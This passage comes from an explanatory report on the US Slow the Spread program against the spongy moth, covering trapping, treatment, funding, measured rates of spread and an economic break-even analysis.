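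The North Carolina plans also show that planners do not apply the cutoff automatically. Trappers caught 64 males in each of two blocks, but the state planned Btk for the one in Watauga County and mating disruption for the one in Franklin County. The moths may have been more concentrated in the Watauga block, since the counts are totals for whole blocks, or crews may have found egg masses there.

### Checking the treatment

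Crews trap each treated block again to see whether the colony has shrunk. After insecticide, they can trap the same summer, because the caterpillars that died would have been that summer's moths. After mating disruption, they wait until the following year, when any offspring of females that mated despite the scent will be flying. For the camper van's colony, it therefore takes two or three years from the first sizeable catch to learn whether treatment worked, and the action area is wide enough to allow crews that time.

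From 2002 to 2020 the program rated 91 percent of mating disruption treatments and 81 percent of larvicide treatments as successful. Both figures include partial successes, so the share of colonies eliminated may be lower, although Sharov and colleagues reported in 2002 that most treated colonies never reappeared. The annual success rate for larvicides was lowest in 2008, at 64 percent, while the rate for mating disruption never fell below 84 percent.

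Managers save insecticide for the densest colonies, which are harder to push below the Allee threshold, so these rates don't show that mating disruption is the better treatment. Both rates may also overstate how well the treatments work. The rating depends on how much trap catches fall, and most new colonies die out by themselves, so some of the successes would probably have happened without treatment. This bias should be smaller for colonies where a trap already catches dozens of males.

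According to North Carolina's announcement, trappers in Haywood County caught 2,656 males in 2024 and 637 in 2025 after treatment, a fall of 76 percent. The state still planned to treat the area again in 2026. In Currituck County, where nobody treated the colony in 2025, the catch rose from 437 to 850. Two counties are far too few to measure the effect of treatment, especially since the total catch depends on the number of traps, but the counts do show that a large colony can need more than one season of treatment.

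### Redrawing the action area

Planners use the season's catches from the same traps to decide where the action area should be the following year. A computer estimates how many males a trap would have caught at every point between the real traps. Planners then draw the *10-moth line*, which joins the places where the estimate is 10 males per trap. The action area starts about 10 km beyond this line and extends roughly another 100 km into mostly uninvaded land.

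In the evaluation zone behind the line, traps are 5 or 8 km apart. Between 2010 and 2020, traps caught an average of 0.8 males a year in the action area, 20 in the nearer part of the evaluation zone and 76 in the farther part. So the 10-moth line runs through thinly infested woods, well ahead of the places where traps catch hundreds of males.

If catches rise beyond the line, the line moves outward and the action area moves with it. If treatments clear the colonies, the line can move back and the program regains lost ground, as has happened in Ohio. The 1923 barrier, by contrast, followed two river valleys and lost its purpose once the moth had crossed them. A moving zone can't fail in that way, though it can fall back year after year.

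The inner edge of the action area also grew longer, from 2,157 km in 2000 to 2,771 km in 2020, as parts of it advanced and other parts retreated. A longer edge requires more traps even if the zone stays the same width.

The program has tried several ways to save on those traps. When federal funding fell in 2007, planners narrowed the action area to 90 km and then to 80 km. They restored the full 100 km in 2010 because the moth had spread faster in the strips they had stopped treating. In 2012 they kept the width but spaced all the detection traps 3 km apart instead of 2 km, which cut the number per square kilometre by more than half. Tobin had advised against wider spacing four years earlier, and Coleman and Liebhold confirm that the sparser grid detected new colonies poorly.

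Since 2014 the program has used a split grid as a compromise, with traps 2 km apart in the inner half and 3 km apart in the outer half. This takes about 15,000 fewer traps than a 2 km grid throughout and saves about $1.17 million a year. Coleman and Liebhold see no measurable loss from it. That is plausible because the finer grid usually reaches a colony in the outer half before the front does. But the colony will be larger by then, so higher treatment costs may offset some of the saving.

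### Money and organization

Between 2000 and 2020 the program monitored an average of about 68,000 traps a year. The number peaked at 86,250 in 2005 and fell to 46,403 in 2013, under the sparser grid. Crews treated about 179,000 hectares a year, or 0.8 percent of the action area. This figure counts some ground twice because crews often spray Btk blocks twice. Crews can treat so little of the action area because nearly all of it has no colonies, and they use the traps to decide where to treat.

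The program cost an average of $11.3 million a year. The Forest Service paid about $8.7 million of this, and the states paid most of the rest. The program aims to split federal money evenly between trapping and treatment, but trapping's share has moved toward 60 percent as budgets have shrunk. A trap cost $47 in 2001 and $101 in 2020. Traps and the database now cost about $4 million a year, and managers can't cut that spending much without losing track of colonies, so most of any shortfall comes out of treatment. If federal funding falls by an eighth, from $8 million to $7 million, the amount left after trapping falls by a quarter, from $4 million to $3 million.

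Each year the Forest Service awards a grant to a nonprofit, the Slow the Spread Foundation, which passes the money on to the states for trapping and treatment. The foundation also hires trappers directly where a state can't and buys the active ingredient for mating disruption. It has one administrative officer and a board drawn from the participating states, and is modeled on the national program to eradicate the cotton boll weevil. The states arrange their own insecticide spraying, while the Forest Service runs mating disruption everywhere under a single contract to get a better price.

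Sharov and colleagues value the foundation because it can easily shift federal money between states as the moth moves. This matters because the state that pays for a treatment may not be the one that benefits most. Kentucky has belonged to the program since 2001 without ever needing a treatment, which Coleman and Liebhold attribute partly to its neighbors' success. If each state had to fund its own work, Ohio would have little reason to pay to keep moths out of Kentucky.

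The arrangement also depends on the money arriving on time. Planners need to know their budget by December because the states must consult residents, write environmental assessments and hire aircraft by April, when the eggs can hatch. A grant that arrives in June is too late for that year's Btk treatments.

### Quarantine and distant colonies

Coleman and Liebhold write that Slow the Spread would become ineffective without the quarantine behind it and eradication ahead of it. The federal Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles much of the quarantine and eradication work with the states.

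The quarantined area begins at the 10-moth line, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Spongy moth management programs*. APHIS's annual report for 2024 lists the moth as established in all or parts of 20 states and the District of Columbia. Inspectors there check and certify goods before they leave for uninfested areas, and sign agreements with businesses on how to handle them. Lumber yards, nurseries and Christmas tree lots are typical high-risk sites. Each egg mass that inspectors intercept could otherwise have started a colony that trappers would need to find. Inspections probably slow the front most when they prevent the longest jumps, which matter far more than the number of colonies in Sharov and Liebhold's model.

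Quarantines don't catch everything, so states beyond the action area run their own traps. Idaho, more than 1,000 km from the front, set 2,186 traps, or about one for every 100 km², and caught a single male, in the town of Sandpoint (Eidson, Eckberg and Valdez, 2024, *Spongy Moth Monitoring Program Summary Report 2024*). The state ordered denser trapping there for 2025, which caught three more moths, and the Idaho Department of Lands planned to set traps densely throughout Sandpoint in 2026.

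Four males may mean a tiny colony or just a few strays. But Idaho can't leave the matter to Slow the Spread, because the action area wouldn't reach Sandpoint for many decades. By then, a surviving colony would have become a second main infestation with its own front.

### The program since 2023

In June 2023 the program passed 10 million acres treated, or about 4 million hectares. The U.S. Forest Service's *Slowing the spread* (2023) reported about 62,000 traps and 11 participating state agencies at that time. The number of traps was somewhat below the long-run average, as expected with the split grid.

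The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota cancels invasive moth treatment after federal funds cut* (2025) reported on April 9 that the state would not spray that spring, for the first time in two decades, because money promised by the Department of Agriculture had not arrived. *Federal funding delays disrupt state management efforts for invasive spongy moths*, from the local radio station WTIP, also blamed delayed federal funding. Missing a year may matter more in Minnesota than in most places because sparse colonies are more likely to survive along the northern part of the front.

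The rest of the program continued. North Carolina treated its Haywood County colonies in 2025. The West Virginia Department of Agriculture's *WVDA Lymantria dispar Program State Report* lists 3,233 delta traps in the state's action area that year and 623 milk carton traps behind it. Crews mapped three areas on finer grids and checked one earlier treatment, but treated no colonies. The report does not indicate that funding was the reason, and a state can easily go a year without a colony worth treating.

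Wisconsin also completed its 2025 trapping. *Field Notes*, the newsletter of the state's agriculture department (DATCP), reports that moth counts fell sharply that year as the state's worst outbreak on record ended. The outbreak began in 2019 and defoliated about 320,000 hectares in its three worst years. With it over, the program will probably have fewer new colonies to deal with for a few years, so a smaller budget would do less harm than it would have during the outbreak.

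The Forest Service and its partners in 11 states completed the 2026 season's treatments, according to the U.S. Forest Service's news page *Invasive species*. North Carolina alone planned nine treatment blocks. The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2027 put later seasons in doubt. The request would cut all funding for State, Private and Tribal Forestry, the part of the Forest Service that helps landowners outside the federal forests, according to Hill Heat's notice of a Senate hearing, *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). More than 60 percent of Slow the Spread's aerial applications have been on nonfederal land, and *Assessing the FY2027 Federal Budget Proposal* (2026), an analysis by NAISMA, an association of invasive-species managers, warns that the cuts could affect projects in which several jurisdictions share the cost. Congress sets the final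 budget and may not agree to the cuts.

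## How much the program has slowed the moth

Coleman and Liebhold report that the front advanced an average of 2.6 km a year from 2000 to 2020. They put the historical rate at 19.6 km a year, so the spread has slowed by 87 percent, well beyond the program's goal of 60 percent. The front moved about 55 km over those 21 years; at the historical rate it would have moved about 412 km. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference the program caused, because crews worked along the whole front and left no stretch untreated for comparison.

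### From trap catches to a rate of spread

Each year a computer uses the trap catches to map lines where a trap would be expected to catch 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 males. Tobin explains that analysts measure how far each line has moved since the previous year and average the six distances. If the lines move outward by 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 km, the moth has spread 5 km that year. The program does this in 12 zones between Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the North Carolina coast.

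Treatment could distort the result, because the synthetic scent that keeps males from finding females also keeps them from finding traps. But all the lines except the 1-moth line come from traps in the evaluation zone, where crews rarely treat anything, so the distortion is probably small.

Wind is a bigger problem because males that blow in from the main infestation can push the lines outward without founding colonies, and the lines then fall back the next summer. Tobin's yearly rates for 2000 to 2006 rise and fall as you would expect if this happens often: −4.0, 13.8, −0.4, 12.6, −9.8, 4.8 and 6.7 km.

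These swings matter much less over two decades. A line drawn 10 km too far out adds 10 km to one year's spread and takes 10 km off the next, so only errors in the first and last lines affect the average. Even if those two lines were each misplaced by 20 km in opposite directions, the 21-year average would be wrong by less than 2 km a year.

Coleman and Liebhold give a standard error of 1.8 km for the average, which seems to describe the variation from year to year. The 95 percent range is therefore roughly −1 to 6.4 km a year, and even 6.4 km would be a 67 percent reduction. This calculation treats the years as independent. They probably aren't, because Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues found in *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth* that the moth advances in regular pulses.

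The measured rate of spread also depends somewhat on which line is used. When spread slows, the lines move closer together, which Tobin calls boundary compression. If the 1-moth and 300-moth lines end up 40 km closer after 20 years, the outer line has advanced 2 km a year less than the inner one. Averaging the rates for all six lines gives a figure between those two.

### Measured rates by region and year

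Coleman and Liebhold report these averages for 2000 to 2020:

| Zone | Area | Rate of spread (km per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michigan's Upper Peninsula | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| 2 | Northern Wisconsin, Minnesota | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | Central Wisconsin, Minnesota | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Southern Wisconsin, northern Iowa | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | Illinois | −4.4 | 5.2 |
| 6 | Indiana | −0.9 | 2.6 |
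| 7 | Western Ohio | −1.6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | Eastern Ohio, Kentucky | −3.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | West Virginia, Kentucky, eastern Tennessee, western Virginia | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | Central Virginia and North Carolina | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 11 | Eastern Virginia and North Carolina | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 12 | Appalachian Mountains from West Virginia to North Carolina | 5.7 | 1.7 |

The moth advanced 9.6 km a year in the north and 1.6 km in the south, and retreated 2.3 km a year in the centre. The northern rate is 51 percent below the historical one, so that region missed the goal. The average retreat in the centre is about as large as its standard error, so the yearly rates alone can't distinguish a retreat from a stationary front. The map gives clearer evidence of a retreat. The inner edge of the action area there has moved back about 90 km, mostly because of Ohio, into counties already under quarantine.

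The 12 zone averages have a mean of 4.2 km rather than 2.6, which would make the reduction 79 percent. Coleman and Liebhold don't explain the difference. They may have weighted the zones unequally, or some zones may lack data for some years, since Michigan left the program once the front had crossed the Upper Peninsula. Either way, the program met its goal on average.

The longest record of treatment comes from the mountains of Virginia and West Virginia. Sharov and colleagues report that the moth spread 21 to 26 km a year there before crews began removing colonies in 1990, and 8.4 km a year from 1990 to 1995. Sharov and Liebhold calculated a 59 percent drop. The Appalachian zone has averaged 5.7 km a year since 2000, so the slowdown has lasted three decades and can't be just a lull between two pulses of spread.

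Spread across the whole front peaked at 18 km in 2008, almost the historical rate. In the zones from central Wisconsin to eastern Ohio, the rates ranged from 25 to 74 km. Colonies don't grow across 74 km in a year, so either males blew in or many sparse colonies became detectable at once. Coleman and Liebhold note that the surge coincided with large outbreaks in quarantined counties, but they add that the peaks in catch per trap, one of which came in 2008, do not match the years of extensive outbreaks. The link with outbreaks is therefore less certain for 2008 than for the earlier surges in Virginia and West Virginia.

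The program missed its 60 percent goal in five of the years between 2000 and 2020, but in none from 2013 onward. The goal has also become stricter. Sharov and colleagues gave it as 10 km a year in 2002, and it is now 7.8 km a year.

In June 2023 the U.S. Forest Service reported that the program had cut the moth's rate of spread by 83 percent, which corresponds to 3.3 km a year if the agency used the same baseline. It did not say which years it had averaged. If 3.3 km is also an average since 2000, the front must have advanced about 11 km a year in 2021 and 2022 to raise the average from 2.6 km. This would fit the large Wisconsin outbreak of those years. Moth counts in Wisconsin fell sharply in 2025, so the northern front has probably slowed again.

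### The choice of baseline

The 19.6 km figure averages two estimates, one from historical records and one from Sharov and Liebhold's model. Both roughly match the front's speed in the decades just before treatment began. The averages Liebhold lists for earlier periods are much lower. The table compares the program's results with several possible baselines, using both the published average and the mean of the 12 zones.

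| Baseline | Historical rate (km per year) | Reduction if the front now moves 2.6 km | Reduction if it moves 4.2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records for 1966–1989 | 20.9 | 88% | 80% |
| Program's baseline | 19.6 | 87% | 79% |
| Sharov and Liebhold's model | 17 | 85% | 75% |
| Average for 1900–1989 | 8.8 | 70% | 52% |
| Records for 1916–1965 | 2.8 | 7% | None (50% faster) |

Using Sharov and Liebhold's lower estimate barely changes the calculated slowdown. The choice of comparison period matters far more, because the front moved about as slowly between 1916 and 1965 as it has under the program.

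The 1916–1965 rate is a poor guide to how fast the moth would spread today without treatment. Crews were running a barrier zone for part of that time, and people traveled less by car and towed fewer trailers. The years from 1966 to 1989 are more like the present, so they are the better baseline.

They may still overstate the moth's untreated speed, because the period includes 1981, the worst year of defoliation on record. The Forest Service counted about 650,000 hectares affected by the moth in 2022, an eighth of the 1981 area. If outbreaks well behind the front help drive it forward, the moth should spread more slowly now than in the early 1980s, even without treatment.

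A single baseline also can't suit every region. It is probably too low for the Appalachians, where trap catches showed the moth spreading 21 to 26 km a year just before treatment began. It may also be too low for Wisconsin, where the moth has consistently spread faster than elsewhere. If so, the program has cut the northern rate by more than 51 percent. Indiana and Illinois have little earlier data for comparison, because the moth had barely reached them when the program started.

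Coleman and Liebhold nonetheless assume a spread rate of 19.6 km a year everywhere when they map where the moth would be without the program. On their map, the moth occupies all of North Carolina, Ohio, Indiana, Virginia and Wisconsin, and has probably reached Missouri, Georgia and South Carolina. The map almost certainly exaggerates the program's effect, because they assume the moth would have advanced at full speed even across hot lowlands and open farmland.

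### Heat, farmland and a fungus

Summer heat is the best-supported rival explanation, but it applies to only part of the front. The moth's range has shrunk on the coastal plain of Virginia and North Carolina. In *Supraoptimal temperatures influence the range dynamics of a non-native insect*, Tobin, Gray and Liebhold (2014) found that over 20 years the moth spread more slowly where caterpillars and pupae spent more time above their optimal temperature. Later experiments, described by Walter and Liebhold, suggest that this is because extreme heat makes eggs less viable, impairs the growth of caterpillars and kills some of them.

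Crews have treated very little of eastern Virginia, yet the front in the coastal zone has advanced only 1 km a year. This is the closest thing to an untreated comparison, but it is biased because managers left the area alone on the grounds that few colonies were growing there. Eastern West Virginia has also had few treatments, and no moth populations are increasing there. Researchers have suggested heat, unsuitable trees and hilly ground as reasons, but Coleman and Liebhold say nobody has tested these adequately.

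Heat may also become less of an obstacle to the moth. Faske, Thompson and colleagues (2019) collected egg masses from the Appalachians and the coastal plain to study how the moth responds to high temperatures. Walter and Liebhold cite the study as part of the evidence that moths from hotter places tolerate heat better.

In the Midwest, the moth has to cross farmland with few suitable trees. In *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation* (2007), Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues measured how sparse populations do there without treatment. They divided the land into cells 5 km across, left out any cell within 1.5 km of treated ground, and checked whether the estimated catch in each cell held steady or rose from one year to the next. They pooled the results for 1996 to 2004 by region.

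In Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, moth populations held steady or grew in fewer than half of the cells, regardless of how many moths they started with. The front there would therefore probably have moved slowly even without a program. In Wisconsin, a population was more likely than not to hold or grow once traps caught about two males each, compared with about 21 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina.

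Ohio is partly an exception. Coleman and Liebhold describe intense population growth around Columbus and in southern Ohio, and credit treatments with clearing counties the moth had already occupied. Colonies growing that fast would probably have spread without treatment, so the retreat in Ohio is better evidence for the program than the stalled front in Indiana or Illinois, although poor habitat must have made the crews' work easier.

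Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues also found that, within each region, the front moved more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger. The correlation was −0.74 in Wisconsin, −0.88 in the Midwest and −0.95 in the southern states. This suggests that natural conditions, such as how many moths arrive from elsewhere, account for much of the year-to-year variation. But part of the correlation arises because both measurements use the same trap catches. When catches rise, more populations count as growing and the lines move outward.

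Excluding the coastal zone and the four Midwestern ones is a crude way to allow for the effects of heat and farmland. Spread in the other seven zones averaged 8.5 km a year, 57 percent below the historical rate. This is close to the 59 percent fall in the Appalachians in the 1990s, and it is a fairer summary of the moth's spread in forests that suit it.

The Appalachian front may have slowed so soon after 1990 because of *Entomophaga maimaiga*, a fungus that kills the caterpillars. Neither heat nor farmland explains the timing. Scientists first found the fungus in North American spongy moths in 1989, just as the historical baseline ends and a year before crews in the mountains began removing colonies. Any comparison of the moth's speed before and after 1990 therefore includes both the arrival of the fungus and the start of treatment.

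The fungus helps end outbreaks, which would leave fewer egg masses for people to carry away. It can also kill many caterpillars where moths are sparse, so it may slow the growth of colonies ahead of the front. The second effect could be large, because in the earlier worked case, halving the colonies' growth rate cut the front's speed almost by half.

Tobin also suggests that because slower spread brings the dense populations closer to the moderately infested woods near the front, the fungus might reach those woods more easily. Treatment and the fungus would then reinforce each other, and no calculation could neatly separate their effects.

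The fungus probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. It has not prevented large outbreaks since 2000, and it didn't prevent the surge of 2008 or the steady advance through Wisconsin. Quarantine and the suppression of outbreaks also reduce the supply of egg masses. The quarantine may be necessary for the slowdown, but it can't be the only cause, because it was already in force when the moth was spreading at 21 km a year.

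### Evidence from cutbacks and treated colonies

The program's supporters most readily cite the agreement between Sharov and Liebhold's prediction of a 54 percent reduction and the observed 59 percent. The agreement is weaker for the whole front, where a 54 percent reduction from 19.6 km a year would leave a speed of 9 km a year, but the published average is 2.6. If the model is right, removing colonies accounts for about 62 percent of the total slowdown and something else accounts for the rest. Or the model may underestimate the effect of treatment, since it assumes that every colony left alone will grow.

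From 2007 to 2009, crews treated a narrower zone, and the moth spread faster in the strip they stopped treating. This is the most direct evidence that treatment slows the front, because heat, farmland and the fungus did not change when treatment stopped. But planners chose the strip nearest the main infestation, where the most moths arrive and which a pulse of outward spread would probably reach first. They also replaced the strip's traps, which were 2 km apart, with a sparser grid, so measurements there became less precise. Coleman and Liebhold don't report how much faster the moth spread.

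The action area was at its narrowest in 2008, but the narrowing was too slight to have caused most of that year's surge. Tobin had forecast the effect of a narrower zone by drawing a straight line between the speeds measured under the full program and the estimates for no program. The line gives 4.9 km a year for an action area 100 km wide and 7.8 km for one 80 km wide. In the earlier worked case, based on Sharov and Liebhold's equation, the same change raises the speed from 8.7 to 11.0 km a year. Both results for the narrower zone are far below the 18 km of 2008, and the colonies that crews left untreated in 2007 had only a year to grow.

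In 2012–2013, the program used sparser traps, 3 km apart throughout the action area, and did a poor job of finding new colonies. It still met its goal every year from 2013 to 2020, although any speedup of the front caused by missed colonies should have appeared over the next few years.

This doesn't show that the missed colonies were harmless. The sparser grid lasted only two seasons, and the 2 km grid that returned to the inner half in 2014 would have found many of those colonies before the front reached them. The episode provides good evidence that closer traps find more colonies, but little evidence about the front's speed.

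A longer cutback is harder to reconcile with a large effect of treatment. Crews treated about 269,000 hectares in 2004 but only 120,000 in 2020, and the front did not speed up as treatment declined. The average catch per trap also fell, as did the number of suspected new colonies after 2011. These figures fit two explanations. The program may have needed less treatment because its earlier work had succeeded and it had become better at choosing targets. Or the moth may have been declining for other reasons, in which case the program is getting credit for a decline it did not cause.

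Comparing years or regions doesn't show how much treatment slows the moth either. Between 2000 and 2006, spread was slightly slower after years of heavy treatment, but the correlation is only −0.37 across six pairs of years and could easily be chance. Crews treated about twice as much land in the north as in either of the other regions, yet the moth spread fastest there. Managers send aircraft to the places where colonies are multiplying, so a simple comparison makes treatment look as if it has no effect or even speeds up the moth.

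**Treated colonies.** Evidence from individual colonies avoids some of these problems. *Evaluating the success of treatments that slow spread* (Walter, Rodenberg and colleagues, 2021) used records of more than 1,000 treatments of new colonies to examine how local conditions and timing affect success. Coleman and Liebhold cite it for their statement that the success rate has risen since the program began. Comparing treated colonies with one another can help managers decide where and when to spray, but it doesn't show how many of the colonies would have died out without treatment.

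Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues' analysis of untreated cells helps to fill this gap. In the Midwest, more than half of untreated populations shrank from one year to the next, so many successful treatments there may have made no difference. In Wisconsin, populations above about two males per trap usually held steady or grew. The program rated 91 percent of its mating disruption treatments as full or partial successes, and nearly half of the area treated this way was in the northern region. If that region's share of the treatments matched its share of the area, at least about 80 percent of its treatments must have succeeded, even if every treatment elsewhere did. Natural decline alone would have made fewer than half of the northern treatments successful.

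The rating is based on how far catches fell in a treated block, so it isn't quite the same measure as the one for untreated cells. Still, the gap is wide enough that we can be fairly sure treatments shrink colonies that would otherwise have survived. Treatments should also slow the front if colonies ahead of it contribute to its advance, and there is strong evidence that they do.

### The program's likely share

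The front has almost certainly moved far more slowly since 2000 than between 1966 and 1989, and the program very likely caused some of this slowdown. A reasonable estimate is that treatment has cut the rate of spread by about half in the forests that suit the moth, mainly in Wisconsin and the Appalachians. This matches the model's prediction and is close to the 57 percent fall in the seven zones outside the Midwest and the coastal plain.

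The figure of one half deserves only moderate confidence. The Appalachian record is part of the evidence for both the model and the seven-zone average, so the three numbers are not independent. The fungus could account for some of the slowdown, and the true effect of treatment could plausibly be a third or two-thirds.

The speeds alone don't rule out an effect near zero. If the moth's natural speed today were 8.8 km a year, its average from 1900 to 1989, the program would have slowed it by only 0.3 km a year, to the 8.5 km in the seven zones. But this would mean that the moth's natural speed in the Appalachians fell by more than half just as crews began removing colonies, and that treatments in Wisconsin made little difference to a front that still advances 8 to 15 km a year.

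The 87 percent figure describes the whole slowdown, so it would overstate the program's own effect. Part of the slowdown comes from places where the moth was likely to struggle anyway. Measuring that part precisely would require leaving some stretches of the front untreated, ideally chosen at random, and watching them for several years. Managers are reluctant to do this because the untreated colonies could set the program back by years. Minnesota's missed season in 2025 is a poor substitute, because it lasted one year and came as the outbreak in neighboring Wisconsin was ending.

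## When slowing is worth more than stopping or eradicating

Even if treatment has halved the moth's speed, the front keeps advancing, and the moth may later invade the woods that crews protect this decade. The delay can still be worth paying for because, as Sharov and colleagues point out, outbreaks recur indefinitely wherever the moth settles. A wood that it reaches ten years later therefore suffers ten fewer years of damage.

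If the front advances 20 km a year, the moth reaches a wood 200 km ahead in ten years. At 10 km a year, it takes twenty. Suppose the moth then does $100 of damage per square kilometre in an average year. Economists discount future damage, because money not needed until later can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, all the damage from year 10 onward has a present value of about $1,680 per km², compared with about $1,120 for the damage from year 20 onward. The delay is therefore worth about $560 per km², a third of the $1,680, even though it doesn't prevent the invasion.

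### The break-even damage

The same reasoning works for a whole front. Let the front be *L* km long, and let a program slow it by Δ*v* km a year. After *t* years the moth occupies *L*Δ*v*·*t* km² less than it would have. If it does *d* dollars of damage per km² each year and the discount rate is *r*, the present value of the damage avoided is

$$\int_0^\infty L\,\Delta v\,t\,d\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{L\,\Delta v\,d}{r^2}$$

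A program that costs *c* dollars a year forever has a present cost of *c*/*r*. Slowing the front therefore pays if

$$d > \frac{c\,r}{L\,\Delta v}$$

Slow the Spread has cost about $11.3 million a year, along a front of roughly 2,200 km. If it slows the moth by 10 km a year, each year's work keeps the moth out of another 22,000 km². This is close to the reduction that Sharov and colleagues forecast in 2002, from about 40,000 to 20,000 km² of newly invaded territory a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the program breaks even if the moth would cause about $21 of damage per km² a year, or 21 cents a hectare, in the area kept free of it. By comparison, treating a hectare once costs about $32.

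Plausible changes in the inputs don't change this figure much. Tobin gives the annual budget as $10–13 million, which puts the break-even between $18 and $24. A discount rate of 7 percent raises the figure to $36, and it is $31 if treatment slows the moth by only a third of the historical rate. It becomes large only if the program has hardly any effect. In the extreme case where treatment slows the moth by just 0.3 km a year, the moth would have to do $685 of damage per km² to justify the cost.

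### When the uninvaded land runs out

The formula assumes that the moth will always have more land to invade. In a limited range, the slowed front eventually reaches the far side too, and from then on the program has nothing left to save. If *X* is the distance from the front to the far side, *v*₀ the untreated speed and *v*₁ the treated speed, the value of the damage avoided becomes

$$\frac{L\,d}{r^2}\left[v_0\left(1-e^{-rX/v_0}\right)-v_1\left(1-e^{-rX/v_1}\right)\right]$$

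The next table uses the same budget, front length and discount rate, with speeds of 20 and 10 km a year. The program ends when the range is full.

| Uninvaded distance ahead of the front (km) | Years until the range is full, untreated | Break-even damage (dollars per km² a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | – | 21 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 27 |
| 500 | 25 | 44 |
| 200 | 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 5 | 206 |

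Because of discounting, the distant edge of the range has almost no effect on the break-even point. Sharov and colleagues thought the moth would need at least another century to fill its range, and at that distance the break-even point is the same as for unlimited land. It rises steeply only over the last few hundred kilometres. Sharov and Liebhold likewise concluded that slowing an invader can be worthwhile when a relatively small area remains uninvaded.

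### Choosing a target speed

This report has so far treated the program's effect and cost as fixed. In Sharov and Liebhold's bioeconomic model of barrier zones, the manager chooses the target rate of spread. The manager can leave the front at its natural speed, slow it, stop it, or push it back (a negative rate) until the invader is gone. A lower target prevents more damage but costs more, and the best target maximizes the present value of benefits minus costs.

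In a 2004 version of the model, Sharov set out a simple rule for an endless strip of land. Slowing the front by one more kilometre a year spares one more square kilometre for each kilometre of front. Sparing that square kilometre is worth *d*/*r*, the present value of the damage avoided. The manager should therefore keep lowering the target speed until slowing the front by another kilometre a year would cost more than *d*/*r*.

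If the invader occupies a limited area, eradication has an extra advantage because the spending ends once the invader is gone. The net benefit can then have two peaks, one at slowing and one at eradication. Suppose, for example, that an invader fills one end of a long strip and advances at 20 km a year into 1,000 km of uninvaded land. It does $48 of damage per km² a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Slowing the advance by *u* km a year costs $50*u*² a year for each kilometre of front. Slowing it by 10 km a year therefore costs $5,000 a year per kilometre of front, about what Slow the Spread pays, and each further reduction costs more than the last.

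| Target rate of spread (km per year) | Net benefit if the infested part is 100 km long (thousand dollars per km of front) | Net benefit if it is 200 km long |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (do nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 102 | 102 |
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| −5 | 171 | 15 |
| −15 | 266 | 72 |

Eradication is the best choice for the smaller infestation and slowing is best for the larger one. Pushing the front back 15 km a year costs over $61,000 per kilometre annually, but it clears the smaller infestation, which is 100 km deep, in less than seven years. The larger one, at 200 km, takes more than thirteen. Pushing the front back only 5 km a year is a poor option for the larger infestation because it takes 40 years.

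Stopping is a poor choice in both columns. Slowing the front from 1 km a year to zero costs an extra $1,950 a year per kilometre of front, but the square kilometre it spares is worth only $1,200. The manager also has to keep paying forever. If damage were high enough to justify stopping the front indefinitely, it would often justify spending more for a limited time to eradicate the invader.

Sharov and Liebhold found that the best policy changes from eradication to slowing, and finally to doing nothing, as the infested area grows, the damage per km² falls, or the discount rate rises. A high discount rate makes eradication less worthwhile because most of the spending comes early and much of the benefit comes late. The sequence is consistent with federal practice, which is to eradicate colonies far from the main infestation but only slow the front.

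Eradication can also cost more than the smooth curve in this example implies. White and Hastings quote a warning by Myers and colleagues that removing the last 1–10 percent of a population may take as much money and effort as removing the rest. A program that only slows a front doesn't have to find every moth on the continent, though its crews face the same problem on a small scale in each colony.

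Stopping the spread becomes attractive at natural barriers, such as a lake or a wide belt without host trees, where holding the front is much cheaper than it is a few kilometres to either side. *Optimal strategies for utilizing host plant distributions to slow the spread* (Lampert and Liebhold, 2026) models the spongy moth in forests with such gaps and finds that treating around the gaps makes containment considerably cheaper. Its best plan uses mating disruption on the side nearer the moth-free area, where moths are few, and pesticide on the side nearer the main infestation, with little overlap between the two.

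Stopping an invasion can also be nearly as hard as eradicating it. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment for the management of invasive plants* defines containment as keeping a species from establishing beyond a set boundary. Seeds will sometimes cross any boundary, so managers must be able to eradicate whatever grows on the other side. The review concludes that many infestations are no easier to contain than to eradicate. This is less of a problem for a slowing program, which can miss some colonies and still gain time.

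### How much damage the moth does

Slowing the moth is therefore worthwhile only if the moth does more than about $21 of damage per km² a year. The standard estimate comes from *Potential benefits of slowing the gypsy moth's spread* (Leuschner, Young and colleagues, 1996). According to Sharov and colleagues, the estimate included reductions in future damage and in the cost of suppressing outbreaks, and the benefits were at least three times the program's cost. At the program's present cost and an assumed slowdown of 10 km a year, a 3 to 1 ratio corresponds to damage of about $62 per km² a year.

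Lampert reports a much higher value from the same study. Slowing the moth by 4 km a year along about 800 km of front was worth $795 million in total, or $50.9 million a year. The two figures agree if the benefits run for 25 years at a discount rate of 4 percent, so those were presumably the assumptions. Slowing the front by this much spares about 3,200 km² a year, so the annual value is about $16,000 per square kilometre spared.

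At that price, a year of Slow the Spread would be worth about $350 million, some 30 times its cost. The ratio of 3 to 1 is a minimum, and it may assume a different slowdown or a more expensive program. But two readings of the same study differ tenfold, which is a reason not to rely on either number, although both put the program's benefits well above its cost.

A cruder calculation also puts average annual losses above $21 per km². Wallner (1997), in *Global Gypsy*, estimated that the moth caused more than $30 million in losses a year between 1980 and 1996. The average would fall below $21 per km² only if those losses were spread over at least 1.4 million km², about twice the area of Texas. The moth occupied much less than that at the time.

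Most of the uncertainty concerns towns and suburbs. *The cost of gypsy moth sex in the city*, a case study of Baltimore, notes that earlier research placed the greatest losses in residential areas but didn't measure them well. It combined two inventories of the city's trees with a range of outbreak scenarios to estimate the possible costs. A homeowner may pay to remove a dead oak worth very little as timber, so the value of slowing the front depends heavily on whether suburbs or cornfields lie ahead of it, which an average for the whole front doesn't show.

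### Where along the front to spend

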